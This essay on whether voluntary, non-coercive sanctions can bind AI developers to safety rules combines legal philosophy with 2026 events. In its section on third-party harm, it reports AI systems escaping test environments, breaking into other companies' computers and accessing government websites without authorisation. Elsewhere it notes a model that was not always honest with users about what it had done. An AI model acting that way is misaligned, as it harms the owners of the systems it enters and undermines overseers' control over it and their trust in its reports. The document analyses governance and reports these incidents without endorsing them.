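# Whether non-coercive sanctions can make rules on AI development binding

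## Rules on AI development and what it means for a rule to bind

Rules on AI development tell companies how they may train, test and release AI models. Governments have written some of them into law. Companies wrote or signed many others themselves, with no fines or court orders to enforce them. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety promises. President Trump called it "morally binding," but it carries no consequences for a breach, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Whether disapproval, lost business and pressure from competitors can hold a company to such a promise depends first on what "binding" means, and on how much the company would gain by breaking it.

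### Developers, training runs, compute and deployment

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six companies that signed, five of which are frontier developers: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The sixth, Nvidia, mainly sells the chips they train on. All six are American, so the list leaves out developers in other countries.

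A training run is the computation in which a model learns from data or from feedback on its actions, before or between releases. Compute means the chips and processing time used to train or run AI models. Deployment means putting a model to use, either inside the company or for outside customers. For example, a developer can use a model to write code for its engineers for months before any customer sees the model.

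Rules can apply to each of these. For training runs, the obvious rule is a duty to stop when a test shows a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains such a rule. It defines High and Critical levels of capability in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. OpenAI tests its models in each area. A model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" at that point until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It has also promised adequate safeguards during the development of such a model, even if nobody plans to release it. OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached these levels and whether the safeguards are adequate.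 A group of its leaders makes a recommendation, top management accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

This rule already applies to a model. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, the company had said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). A rewrite can tighten a rule or loosen it, but the company that has to obey this rule can also change it just when obeying becomes burdensome.

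*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require cloud providers to find out who rents very large amounts of compute, keep records and report high-risk customers, much as banks must know who holds an account. The duty would apply above a threshold that the government could change as the technology changed, so that it covered frontier training runs without affecting ordinary customers.

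A rule on deployment might require a developer to complete outside testing before release. As Business Standard noted in *US AI accord*, frontier developers do much of their own safety testing, so each is the main judge of its own models. OpenAI's promise in the Preparedness Framework is much weaker than a duty to complete an outside test, because the company will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". In November 2026 OpenAI went further in practice. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that are to assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They could presumably carry out a required test, but their presence alone does not oblige OpenAI to wait for the result.

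### Three meanings of "binding"

A rule can be binding in obligation, meaning that those it addresses have a duty to follow it, whether or not they do. On a road where everybody speeds and nobody thinks worse of anybody for it, drivers still have a legal duty to obey the speed limit, even though they don't treat it as their standard and it doesn't slow them down.

The speaker may also mean that the rule has collective acceptance, which is when members of a group share an attitude of treating a rule as the standard for judging their own and each other's conduct. The members of a gang may all hold that nobody talks to the police, and despise anyone who does. But none of them has a duty to keep silent about a murder. And if each of them talks as soon as a prosecutor offers a shorter sentence, then even if they sincerely despise themselves afterwards, the code has not changed what they do.

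The remaining meaning concerns conduct. A rule is binding in effect if developers keep it even when that means giving something up, either because it is the rule or because of what happens if they break it. Shopkeepers who pay a protection racket follow a rule that is binding in this sense. They have no duty to pay and would not blame a neighbour who refused, but they pay because they don't want their windows broken.

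The burden of complying matters in this definition because easy compliance is poor evidence that a rule binds. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* mentions that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures in some form, or had promised them before. A company that keeps doing what already suited it has not shown that the accord binds it.

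It is harder to show that a company acted because of a rule. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" of the company's standards, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). The company's own rule may have stopped the release, but OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit from the state of Florida and questions from the Australian government. The model was also not always honest with users about what it had done, which makes for a bad product. Any of these motives could have produced the same announcement. If OpenAI acted out of fear of a court, the episode is evidence about the power of the state, and we learn little from it about voluntary rules.

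Whether rules on AI can bind without fines and court orders is mainly a question of whether they change what developers do, since a duty that every developer ignores protects nobody from a dangerous model. Duty and collective acceptance still matter as possible causes of compliance. An executive who believes the company has a duty to the public to finish a safety test may finish it even at a loss. A developer whose peers treat the test as their standard may finish it because it shares that standard, or just to avoid their contempt. How often these motives lead to compliance depends on how strong the incentives against it are.

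### What a developer gains by breaking a rule

In this invented example, two frontier developers, A and B, have both accepted a rule that outsiders must finish testing a model before its release. Each can keep the rule or break it. The figures, also invented, show what each developer earns in a period, in millions of dollars, with A's earnings first.

| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
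| **A keeps the rule** | 1,000 / 1,000 | ? / 1,400 |
| **A breaks the rule** | 1,400 / ? | 600 / 600 |

If both wait for the tests, each earns 1,000. If one releases early while the other waits, the early one takes customers from its competitor and earns 1,400. Once cooperation has broken down, each earns 600. Neither has a lead any more, both pay for hurried launches and repairs, and customers have grown wary.

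The question mark stands for what a developer earns if it waits for its test while its competitor sells. The reader can choose any number below 600, or use 300 if they have no preference. The number must be below 600 because a developer whose competitor has already broken the rule can earn 600 by breaking it too. If it could earn more by waiting, it would keep waiting, and one developer's breach would not lead the other to break the rule.

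With any number below 600, the two developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. If B keeps the rule, A earns 1,400 by breaking it and 1,000 by keeping it. If B breaks the rule, A earns 600 by breaking it too and 300, or whatever number you chose, by keeping it. A earns more by breaking the rule either way, and so does B. So if both look only at one period's earnings, both break the rule and earn 600 each, when they could have earned 1,000 each by keeping it.

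The temptation is what a developer gains by breaking a rule while the others keep it. In this illustration it is 1,400 − 1,000 = 400, or $400 million a period, since the developer would have earned 1,000 anyway by waiting. The lone keeper's payoff doesn't affect it. Each developer also loses 1,000 − 600 = 400 per period once both break the rule, but this loss is a separate quantity that equals the temptation only because of the figures chosen.

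Your number for the lone keeper's earnings does affect how large the sanction must be (a sanction is a cost that someone imposes on a rule-breaker because of the breach). While B keeps the rule, a sanction that costs A more than 400 makes breaking it unprofitable. If B has already broken the rule, the sanction on A has to exceed 600 minus your number, which is 300 if the lone keeper earns 300 and 500 if it earns 100. So if your number is below 200, a sanction just large enough to prevent the first breach would be too small to stop the second developer from breaking the rule too.

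In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI argued that a cautious developer is at a competitive disadvantage without shared standards, and that its own pause in training that September had hurt its competitive position. OpenAI has some reason to emphasize this harm because it wants standards for everyone, so its account is weak evidence of how large the harm was.

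OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system of High or Critical capability without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than that developer. Even with these conditions, the company is promising to keep its safeguards at full strength only as long as other developers maintain comparable ones.

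The table also assumes that both developers do better when both keep the rule. If the 600s were 1,100s, again as an illustration, both would prefer to have no test. Neither would then have a commercial reason to punish the other for skipping it, even though people outside the industry might need the test just as much as before.

### Harm to third parties

Third-party harm is harm to people who neither buy from, invest in nor work for the company that causes it. The incidents of 2026 suggest what it can look like. The Korea Times reported that an OpenAI system escaped from its closed test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company, and that systems from Anthropic, Google and Meta had also broken into other companies' systems during tests. OpenAI's models also accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation. Relying on a government website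 does not make someone an OpenAI customer. Australia learned only in September of an intrusion that had happened in June.

The intrusions on the Australian websites took place during internal training and evaluation. Mandatory outside testing before release would have come too late to prevent them, which is a good argument for also having rules on training runs and on deployment inside the company.

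The payoff table leaves out this harm because it records only what the developers earn. Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that the unfinished test would have revealed a flaw with a small chance of causing a disaster. OpenAI's framework classifies harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If the disaster would cause $200 billion in damage, all of it to outsiders, and skipping the test adds half a percentage point to its probability, the expected harm is 0.005 × $200 billion, or $1 billion, compared with a private gain of $400 million. The two would be equal at an added probability of 0.2 percentage points. It is doubtful that anyone can estimate such a probability that precisely, and a developer that wants to release has a strong incentive to guess low.

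The developer's gain is a bad measure of the public's gain even if no disaster happens. Some of the $400 million is money the competitor would otherwise have earned. In the illustration, if a company that keeps the rule alone earns $300 million, the competitor earns $700 million less than if both had waited, so the two companies together are $300 million worse off. The developer's gain can also understate the public's. An early release might help somebody find a treatment months sooner, and the developer could not charge for all of that benefit. A rule can therefore be too strict, and a rule that binds in effect is not necessarily a good one.

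Alex Pascal, who heads the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told AP that a race among frontier developers drives unsafe decisions and that the American people bear the costs. He concluded that only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race would reduce the harm. The premise about costs doesn't establish that conclusion by itself, because customers, investors or other developers might punish a company for harming outsiders, either out of concern for them or for fear of being next. But outsiders who buy nothing from the company can't take their business elsewhere, so they would have to depend on others to act.

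## Where the line runs between coercive and non-coercive sanctions

A court can punish a developer on behalf of outsiders by ordering it to pay money, and customers can do so by cancelling their subscriptions. The company loses money either way, but only the court can have the money collected if the company refuses to pay. Lawyers and philosophers have long disagreed about how much that difference matters, and some think that customers who withhold their money are also coercing the company.

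### Sanctions, enforcement and coercion

A loss that follows a breach is a sanction only if someone imposes it because of the breach. If a developer skips a test and then loses customers because its model works badly, that loss isn't a sanction. A tax on compute isn't a sanction either, since developers pay it whether or not they have broken a rule. Enforcement is broader than sanctions and covers whatever people do to get others to follow a rule, including inspections and locked doors.

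Coercion is harder to define. The philosopher Scott Anderson, writing on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, agrees that most people take it to mean threatening someone with something bad unless they do what you want, but he thinks this definition is far from useful. It covers both a journalist who threatens a developer with a harsh article if it skips a safety test and a judge who threatens the developer's executives with prison.

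For voluntary rules, it is more useful to separate sanctions that need a state from those that don't. A coercive sanction is one that a public authority imposes and can ultimately back with physical force. A non-coercive sanction withdraws approval, trade or membership that the sanctioner was free to withhold.

The quickest way to tell a coercive sanction from a non-coercive one is to ask what happens if the company ignores it. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) traces what can follow an unpaid parking ticket. The ticket is only a demand for money, but if the driver doesn't pay, the police may clamp or seize the car, and the driver can end up in jail. A company that ignores a boycott, by contrast, loses the sales anyway, and nobody has to take further action against it.

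Some kinds of pressure fit neither definition. A competitor that sabotages a data centre uses force without any public authority. A supplier that withholds chips it has contracted to deliver is not free to do so. Both would usually be breaking the law.

One could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, or not at all. Wright, in *How to Do Away With Coercion in the Law*, argues that lawyers have no reasonably definite idea of coercion in any context and would do better without the word. Liam Murphy, in Cato Unbound's *Coercion as a Political Concept* (2007), warns that people often build a controversial political theory into a concept and then argue from the definition. For example, someone could define any wage below a fair minimum as coercive, then present minimum wage laws as a defence of freedom. The line used here avoids this problem because calling a sanction coercive implies nothing about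 whether it is fair or how much it hurts.

### The argument that rules need force

A simple argument leads to the conclusion that promises like the White House accord can't bind anyone:

1. A rule binds only if someone enforces it.
2. Enforcement means physical force or the threat of it.
3. So a rule without force behind it doesn't bind.

The classic source of this view is John Austin's *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). As Hathaway and Shapiro explain, Austin held that laws are general commands from a sovereign. A command is a wish backed by a threat to inflict some evil, which Austin called a sanction, on those who don't comply. Whoever makes the threat must be willing and able to carry it out. The sovereign is whoever most of the community habitually obeys and who habitually obeys nobody else. No such sovereign stands above countries, so Austin thought international law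 was not law in the strict sense. Only "moral sanctions" supported it, such as a government's fear of provoking general hostility. A voluntary accord between AI companies would also fail his test, because no sovereign commands it.

Austin supports the full argument less than he seems to, because he rejected the view that sanctions must be violent. Hans Kelsen, a twentieth-century legal theorist who called law the "organization of force", better supports the claim that enforcement means force.

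H.L.A. Hart attacked Austin's theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961), pointing out that much ordinary law doesn't consist of commands. Legislators pass statutes that apply to themselves, and nobody commands a custom. Hart also distinguished between being obliged to do something and having an obligation to do it. If a gunman demands your wallet, you are obliged to hand it over, since refusing could get you killed, but you have no obligation to. By contrast, a witness has an obligation to tell the truth even if nobody could ever catch her lying. Hart concluded that "Law surely is not the gunman situation writ large" (quoted in Kleinfeld 2011, *Enforcement and the Concept of Law*).

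Hart's objection works if "binds" means binding in obligation. A threat is neither sufficient nor necessary for a duty, which Hart traced to rules that people accept as a common standard. But the gunman's order is still very binding in effect. Someone who only wants to know whether developers will finish their safety tests can accept Hart's argument and still suspect that they won't without a threat.

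Joseph Raz challenged the claim that law needs enforcement by imagining a society of angels with a legislature and courts, whose members are so obedient that nobody has to threaten them with sanctions. If the angels have law, law can exist without enforcement. Hathaway and Shapiro find this persuasive but don't rely on it, because many people distrust their intuitions about such strange cases and others are sure that the angels' rules would not really be law. The thought experiment is also of little use for AI developers, because it is doubtful that a developer would give up the $400 million in the invented example.

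Frederick Schauer replied in *The Force of Law* (2015) that theorists learn little about law by asking what it would be like among angels. Coercion may not be part of every conceivable legal system, but real legal systems depend heavily on it. *The Best Laid Plans* (2010), his earlier review of a book by Shapiro, had already made the underlying point that law very often makes us do things we don't want to do, such as paying taxes we consider excessive. Schauer also argued that philosophers overestimate how often people obey the law because it is the law. Most people who have never murdered anyone would have refrained without a statute, so their conduct isn't evidence that they obey statutes.

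Another legal philosopher, Leslie Green, accused Schauer of "naïve empiricism". In *A Reply to Five Friends*, Schauer conceded some of Green's points but held that they still disagreed about the method and substance of legal philosophy. Schauer's kind of question is the relevant one for AI rules, but his evidence comes mostly from legal systems in which the state could always use force. It can show that those systems rely on coercion, but not that nothing else could replace it.

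Even people who want to do the right thing may need enforcement. Anthony D'Amato, an international lawyer, argued that people mostly follow legal rules because they consider them right. Hathaway and Shapiro answer that people may be willing to obey out of moral obligation only because they know that cheats will be punished, so that obeying doesn't make them "suckers". In the invented payoff table, the developer that waits alone is a sucker in this sense. A conscientious developer might therefore wait only if something held the other one back. That is a good reason to want enforcement, but it leaves open whether enforcement has to involve force.

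Enforcement does not have to be perfect either. As Kleinfeld points out, people get away with breaking the law under even the strongest governments, and we still call it law. He treats enforcement as a matter of degree.

### How medieval Iceland managed without police

Hathaway and Shapiro, who both teach law at Yale, mainly dispute the claim that enforcement means force. They argue that people can also enforce rules by what they call outcasting, which is denying rule-breakers the benefits of social cooperation and membership. A community can do this through secondary enforcement rules, their term for rules that tell other people what they must or may do to the offender. In the parking example, a law might order the driver's employer to deduct the fine from his wages.

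Medieval Iceland relied on such rules from 930, when settlers founded a national assembly called the Allthing, until the country submitted to Norway in 1262–64. The Allthing made laws and heard cases, but Iceland had no king, public prosecutors or police. Victims had to bring cases themselves, and when they won, no official carried out the judgment.

The penalties escalated instead. For a petty offence, the loser owed a fine of three marks. If he didn't pay, he became a "lesser outlaw", who lost his property and had to leave the country for three years. If he stayed, he became a full outlaw, exiled for life with no legal rights. Anyone who sheltered an outlaw risked becoming one too. Iceland was so harsh that people had trouble surviving alone, so losing their neighbours' help was serious. Hathaway and Shapiro add that people also complied because they considered the law legitimate and would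 have been dishonoured by defying a judgment.

This shows that a legal system can work without police, but not that it can work without force. Anyone could kill a full outlaw with impunity, and the man who had won the case against him was supposed to do so. An outlaw could earn a pardon by killing three other outlaws. Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that Iceland used violence alongside exclusion, although killing people was dangerous and few were eager to try it. Outlawry is coercive under the distinction drawn above because a public court imposed it and the last step was a killing, even though a private person did the killing.

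Hathaway and Shapiro's other historical case, medieval excommunication, is closer to pure exclusion. Church courts could cut an offender off from the sacraments or, in serious cases, forbid other Christians to talk, eat or do business with him. The church barred itself from most physical punishment, but in some places it could ask the state to use force. In thirteenth-century England, a bishop could ask the royal courts to imprison someone who had stayed excommunicated for forty days. In France, Louis IX refused such requests. Because state help was available only in certain countries and from the thirteenth century, Hathaway and Shapiro infer that the church did not need violence to have a legal system. It is less clear how well excommunication worked by itself. Some historians think that the courts weakened it by overusing it, and one French provincial assembly complained that most of the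 population was excommunicated.

Exclusion requires no force when the benefit being withheld is something other people do for the offender. A government can recall its diplomats from another country, for instance, without that country's cooperation. But when a port forbids an unsafe oil tanker to sail, the crew can leave anyway unless someone stops the ship. Hathaway and Shapiro class the recall of diplomats as "pure" outcasting and the ban on sailing as a "mixed" case. In AI, customers can likewise stop buying from a developer without its cooperation, but a developer told to halt a training run on its own chips can carry on unless someone stops it.

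### Does unpopularity count as enforcement?

In his reply in the *Yale Law Journal*'s online forum, Kleinfeld agrees that outcasting can be a form of legal enforcement, but objects that Hathaway and Shapiro leave enforcement "underspecified", with no principle for distinguishing it from any other unpleasant consequence of breaking a rule. When they discuss President Nixon, who obeyed a Supreme Court order to hand over the Watergate tapes, they count the scorn he would have suffered for disobeying as part of what enforced the order. Kleinfeld thinks that unpopularity is a real disadvantage, but that the threat of it is not legal enforcement.

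Kleinfeld imagines a court ordering a thief to return a painting in a society where everybody ignores such orders. An art lover then persuades the thief to give it back. The result is what the court ordered, but the art lover's power brought it about, not the law's. Kleinfeld concludes that exclusion is legal enforcement only if a secondary enforcement rule requires or permits it. Unlike public scorn, Icelandic outlawry and excommunication meet this condition, because the law specified what others had to do to the offender.

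His condition is sensible for deciding what counts as law, but too strict for deciding whether a rule binds in effect, because a company that keeps a promise out of fear of scorn has still kept it. The White House accord sets no consequences for a breach, so it contains no secondary enforcement rule. If customers left a company that broke it, they would be acting on their own initiative, like the art lover. They might succeed, but the company would find their reaction harder to predict than if the accord had specified who must withhold what from it.

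Kleinfeld's other complaint, that Hathaway and Shapiro don't show that exclusion works, is more damaging to any hope of replacing fines with it. *Outcasting* (2011), their summary of their article for the international law blog Opinio Juris, claims that exclusion can motivate states as powerfully as physical force, and sometimes more so. But the article mostly classifies kinds of exclusion and doesn't show that they work. When another commentator asked them to say more about when exclusion changes what states do, they replied in *Hathaway and Shapiro Respond* (2011) that they had taken only a first step. They have a good case that enforcement doesn't have to mean force, but their argument can't settle whether exclusion would stop a developer with $400 million to gain, as in the invented example.

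### Threats, offers and the power to withhold

Hathaway and Shapiro would also reject the label "non-coercive" for exclusion, because they consider outcasting nonviolent but still coercive. Much of the philosophical debate on this point concerns the difference between threats and offers. According to *Coercive Wage Offers*, most twentieth-century scholars associated coercion with threats and held that offers cannot coerce.

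Suppose that, in the invented example, only one company sells the chips the developer needs, and it announces that it will stop selling them to the developer unless the developer finishes the outside test. The company could be making a threat or offering to keep doing business on new terms.

In a 1969 essay, Robert Nozick answered this by comparing the proposal with a baseline of what would have happened in the normal course of events. If the proposal makes the consequences of an action worse than that, it is a threat. The developer has been buying chips every quarter and expected to continue, so the supplier's announcement counts as a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on the debate, gives an objection by Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices also makes his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a worse offer.

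Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline, which depends on what the other party has a right to expect. The supplier's announcement is a threat if it has signed a contract to deliver the chips. If it has no contract or other duty to sell, it is setting conditions on something it doesn't owe. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought that several baselines were useful and that the choice between them depends on what is at issue. The developer's lawyer might care about the contract, while an engineer planning the next training run cares about the chips she was expecting.

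As Anderson points out in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, these accounts all focus on how the threat changes the recipient's situation. The line this report draws between coercive and non-coercive sanctions depends instead on what powers the party applying the pressure has, so it doesn't require a baseline of expected chip deliveries. It does require knowing what the supplier was free to withhold, and its most serious critic objects on this point.

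Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, argued that economic pressure is coercion and that most of it depends on the state. You pay five cents for a bag of peanuts because the law forbids you to eat them without the owner's consent. Workers need food, and all of it belongs to owners who won't give it away, so property law forces anyone without land or money to work for an employer on the employer's terms. Customers and workers can also put pressure on employers by withholding their money or labour, and an employer who pays high wages for fear that workers will leave is submitting to their will. Hale insisted that calling these pressures coercive did not condemn them.

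He also anticipated the reply that withholding something is not coercive if the law allows it. On that definition, he wrote, every legal system automatically forbids private coercion, so it is pointless to ask whether a particular one does. If coercion means morally unjustified pressure, then condemning pressure because it is coercive is circular.

Hale is right that the state's force protects the chip supplier's refusal. If the developer tried to take the chips, the police would stop it. But they would also stop a developer that had finished every test, because they would be protecting the supplier's property, not punishing the breach of a safety rule. If the sanction is a fine for skipping a test, officials can use force against the developer because it broke that rule. So the distinction holds despite Hale's objection, as long as "non-coercive" doesn't mean that the state has no role or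 that the company has a comfortable choice.

Zwolinski (2026), in *Are Markets Coercive?*, makes the related objection that if coercion is everywhere, as Hale holds, we can't use the concept to pick out the arrangements that deserve criticism. He also rejects the libertarian view that voluntary exchange is non-coercive by definition, and proposes a graduated test instead. Such a test may well be better for judging how bad an arrangement is, but whether a sanction needs a public authority is closer to a yes-or-no question.

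### Eight sanctions

| Sanction | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fine from a regulator | Coercive | If the company doesn't pay, officials can seize its money or property. |
| Court injunction | Coercive | A judge can punish the company or its executives for disobeying, ultimately with prison. |
| Damages for breach of contract | Coercive | A private party sues, but a court sets the sum and officials can collect it. |
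| Licence withdrawn | Coercive if the law forbids operating without one | The company could carry on unless officials stopped it. |
| Sole chip supplier's refusal | Non-coercive if the supplier doesn't owe the chips and acts on its own decision | The supplier keeps its own goods, and needs no action from the developer. |
| Customer boycott | Non-coercive | Buyers keep money that they were free to keep. |
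| Expulsion from an industry body | Non-coercive unless the law requires membership | The other members stop cooperating with the company. |
| Public criticism | Non-coercive | Critics withdraw approval that they never owed. |

An injunction is a sanction only if it follows a breach. If a judge blocks a release in advance, she is preventing a breach, and the sanction is the penalty for defying her order. Although the company agreed to the contract, paying damages is no longer voluntary once a court orders the company to pay.

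The chip supplier's refusal remains the most disputed case. If a government ordered the refusal and could punish the supplier for selling, it would be using the supplier to impose a coercive sanction. Even when the supplier acts alone, its refusal counts as a threat under Nozick's baseline and as coercion under Hale's account. Hale observed that an employer's threat to withhold wages is more effective the harder it is to find another job, and a sole supplier is in the same position as the only employer in town. A non-coercive sanction can also be more severe than a coercive one. For example, a developer that had gained $400 million from a breach would still profit after a coercive fine of $50 million, while a refusal that counts as non-coercive could leave it unable to train its next model.

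Hale would make the same objection to calling a boycott non-coercive, although a customer who leaves usually has far less power than a sole supplier.

Withdrawing a licence is coercive, like barring a tanker from leaving port, because it works only if the offender respects the decision or someone can use force. This classification is disputed because the authority takes back a permission, much as an industry body excludes a member by taking back its membership. If a private certifier withdraws its seal of approval and the law doesn't require one, the company loses only the certifier's endorsement, so the sanction is non-coercive.

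People also disagree about whether public criticism is coercive. *Dicey on the Rise of Legal Collectivism in the 20thC* quotes John Stuart Mill, who put "the moral coercion of public opinion" next to legal penalties as a means of controlling individuals. An essay from the Mises Institute, which promotes free-market economics, argues instead that even constant nagging between spouses is not coercion in any sense close to physical violence, since either of them is free to leave. A company can't leave the public as a spouse can leave a marriage, so Mill has a point about how hard criticism can be to escape. But critics who can only withdraw their approval have no power over a company that doesn't want it, and whether a company wants it may depend on whether it accepts the standard they judge it by.

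## Whether collective acceptance of a rule is enough

Several philosophers argue that groups create rules by accepting them, so acceptance may do more than make a company care about criticism. If they are right, frontier developers could bind themselves to outside testing without a state's help. But these philosophers mostly want to explain how duties, money and governments can exist. Even if a rule exists and creates a duty, a developer may still break it when $400 million is at stake, as in the invented example.

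### Acceptance as a source of duties

A twenty-dollar bill works as money only because people recognise it as money, and John Searle calls such a role a status function. In his essay in *On the Nature of Social and Institutional Reality* (edited by Lagerspetz, Ikäheimo and Kotkavirta, 2001), he remarks that his dog can see somebody carry a ball across a line but can't see him score a touchdown. A touchdown exists only where people count crossing the line as one. Status functions carry rights, duties and permissions, which Searle calls deontic powers, and these give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. Similarly, a tester's report becomes clearance for release only when developers count it as clearance, and from then on a developer without one lacks permission to sell.

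Mäkelä, Hakli and Amadae (2018), in *Understanding Institutions without Collective Acceptance?*, defend Searle and describe how he thinks accepted rules affect conduct: people recognise the reasons that the rules create and weigh them when deciding what to do. This account explains the duty to follow a rule and offers a plausible cause of compliance, but Searle himself grants that many people recognise an obligation and do nothing about it. He also recalls that the American founders, meeting in Philadelphia as British subjects, created a country by acting as if it already existed, and adds that having an army helped.

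Collective acceptance of a rule may not even create a duty to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* gives the example of people who informally use squirrel pelts as money. A trader who refuses your pelt disappoints your expectation but violates no right of yours. According to a rival theory in the same entry, institutional duties come largely from the good an institution does, so a surgeon's rights and duties rest on what patients need. On that view, the duty to finish a safety test would come from the protection the test gives people. A developer that had never accepted the rule could have the same duty, so acceptance would add less than it seems to.

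For Hart, people who accept a rule take the internal point of view, meaning that they treat the rule as a reason to act and as a ground for criticising themselves and each other. A group may go to the cinema every Saturday without anyone criticising a member who stays at home. But if the group has a rule that men bare their heads in church, members will criticise a man who keeps his hat on and think they are justified. Acceptance in this sense can motivate people directly. But Hart also held that a group has a social rule only if its members regularly do what it requires, so he partly assumes compliance.

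Margaret Gilbert asks what entitles the members to scold anyone, in her chapter of Lagerspetz and colleagues' collection. Suppose the heads of developers A and B each believe that every developer should finish its tests. B's head doesn't seem to gain any right to hold A to account just by believing this, even though A's head believes it too.

Gilbert's answer is joint commitment, in which several people commit themselves as a body to accept a rule. None of them can cancel the commitment alone, whereas you could drop a personal decision to give up sugar on your own. Each owes it to the others to conform and may rebuke anyone who doesn't. A mother who tells her daughter off for bringing the cat in can explain why it is her business by saying "It's against our rule!" People don't need a formal agreement, but they do have to make it clear to each other that they are ready to join. This can happen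 gradually, as they begin to speak of "our rule" and nobody objects.

Gilbert's account of joint commitment best explains how developers could owe compliance to each other. It also shows why a safety policy that a company writes for itself is a weak commitment, since the company can cancel it as a person can cancel a personal decision. But only the parties to a joint commitment acquire claims under it. People outside the industry are not parties, so if an untested model harmed them, Gilbert's account alone would give them no grounds for complaint. She expects the parties usually to comply because of the commitment and the others' standing to rebuke them, but allows that passion or weighty moral reasons may lead them not to. She also thinks people can jointly accept a rule that none of them personally believes in.

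Raimo Tuomela develops this last possibility in his chapter of the same collection, where he distinguishes what people accept privately from what they accept as members of a group. When a member of a flat-earth society acts as a member, she should argue from the premise that the earth is flat, whatever she believes privately. An executive could likewise defend the testing rule at an industry meeting and ignore it at a budget meeting, where she acts for her company. For Tuomela, collective acceptance creates duties because the members commit themselves together to a system of norms. It doesn't explain compliance, because he counts a norm as in force only if people obey it to a suitable extent and suitably sanction breaches. Disapproval can be such a sanction, but on his account institutions normally need more than acceptance.

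Another theorist, Jon Elster, goes further and thinks that institutions need formal sanctions such as punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a counterexample, an elaborate and long-standing system of informal trade between members of societies that share no laws. The counterexample is fair, although traders who want to do business again have something to lose by cheating.

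### Rules that nobody gains by breaking

Hindriks and Guala, in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, start with how people behave. On many North American roads with an official limit of 65 miles per hour, people drive at up to 75. If the police reliably fine drivers only from about 75 upwards, drivers have a reason to stay below that speed but little reason to stay below 65. Everybody comes to expect this, and the effective limit is about 75.

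Such a pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody would gain by changing only their own conduct. Hindriks and Guala define institutions as rules in equilibrium. People state the pattern as a rule and follow it, and they keep following it because each does best by doing so while the others do. The definition covers situations with several possible equilibria, in which people need a signal to settle on the same one. For example, two farmers who both try to use a field will end up fighting, but if both let whoever arrived first use it, neither gains by deviating.

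Hindriks and Guala then try to show that Searle's rules can be reduced to rules of this kind. They start with the rule that whoever first occupies a piece of land has the exclusive right to use it, and split it in two: land is the property of its first occupier, and if land is someone's property, that person has the exclusive right to use it. The word "property" is a useful shorthand, but people would behave the same way without it.

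Searle replied that they had introduced the right without deriving it. Their strategies for the farmers are instructions to use the land if you came first and to keep off it if you didn't, and no list of instructions entails that anybody has a right. He added that people drive on the right-hand side because everyone else does, but someone who has made a promise must keep it whether or not others keep theirs. Searle wrote that, for all he knew, most people break most of their promises most of the time, and that this would be irrelevant to his own obligation. He also doubted that real property arose from an equilibrium. Under the American Homestead Act of 1862, settlers could acquire land by living on it and farming it for five years, but the federal government created and enforced the rule, and people cheated despite the enforcement.

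Searle has the stronger argument about duty, but he separates duty from conduct so thoroughly that the duty could survive even if almost everyone ignored it. Hindriks and Guala do explain compliance, but only where keeping the rule is already in people's interest. In the payoff table, each developer does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does, so there is no equilibrium in which both keep it unless the payoffs change. The speed limit example suggests that the written rule might demand a finished test while developers settle on whatever shortened test the others tolerate.

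### How much weight a rule has

In *Institutions and their strength*, Hindriks (2021) extends this theory to situations in which people do gain by breaking the rule. He wants to account for weak institutions, such as a rule against littering in a town where everybody litters. If institutions are regular behaviour, the town has no institution against littering, and if they are rules, it is hard to explain what makes this one weak.

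Hindriks distinguishes accepting a rule from acknowledging it. You accept a rule if you believe you ought to follow it, and you acknowledge it if you expect others to accept it. He imagines a man who thinks it silly to greet acquaintances in the supermarket but knows that other people accept the greeting norm and expect him to comply. Unlike Hart, he thinks that a social norm exists as soon as a substantial number of people expect others to accept it, and that it could exist even if they were all mistaken and nobody accepted it.

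A norm can therefore exist without having any effect. In his terms, it becomes an institution when it makes people noticeably more inclined to comply. Even then, the inclination may be too weak to change what they choose, so few may follow the rule even though everyone feels some pressure to. Frontier developers could be in this position. Each might privately consider outside testing a waste of time but praise it in public because it expects the others to believe in it. They would have a rule, but support for it might disappear once they told each other their private views.

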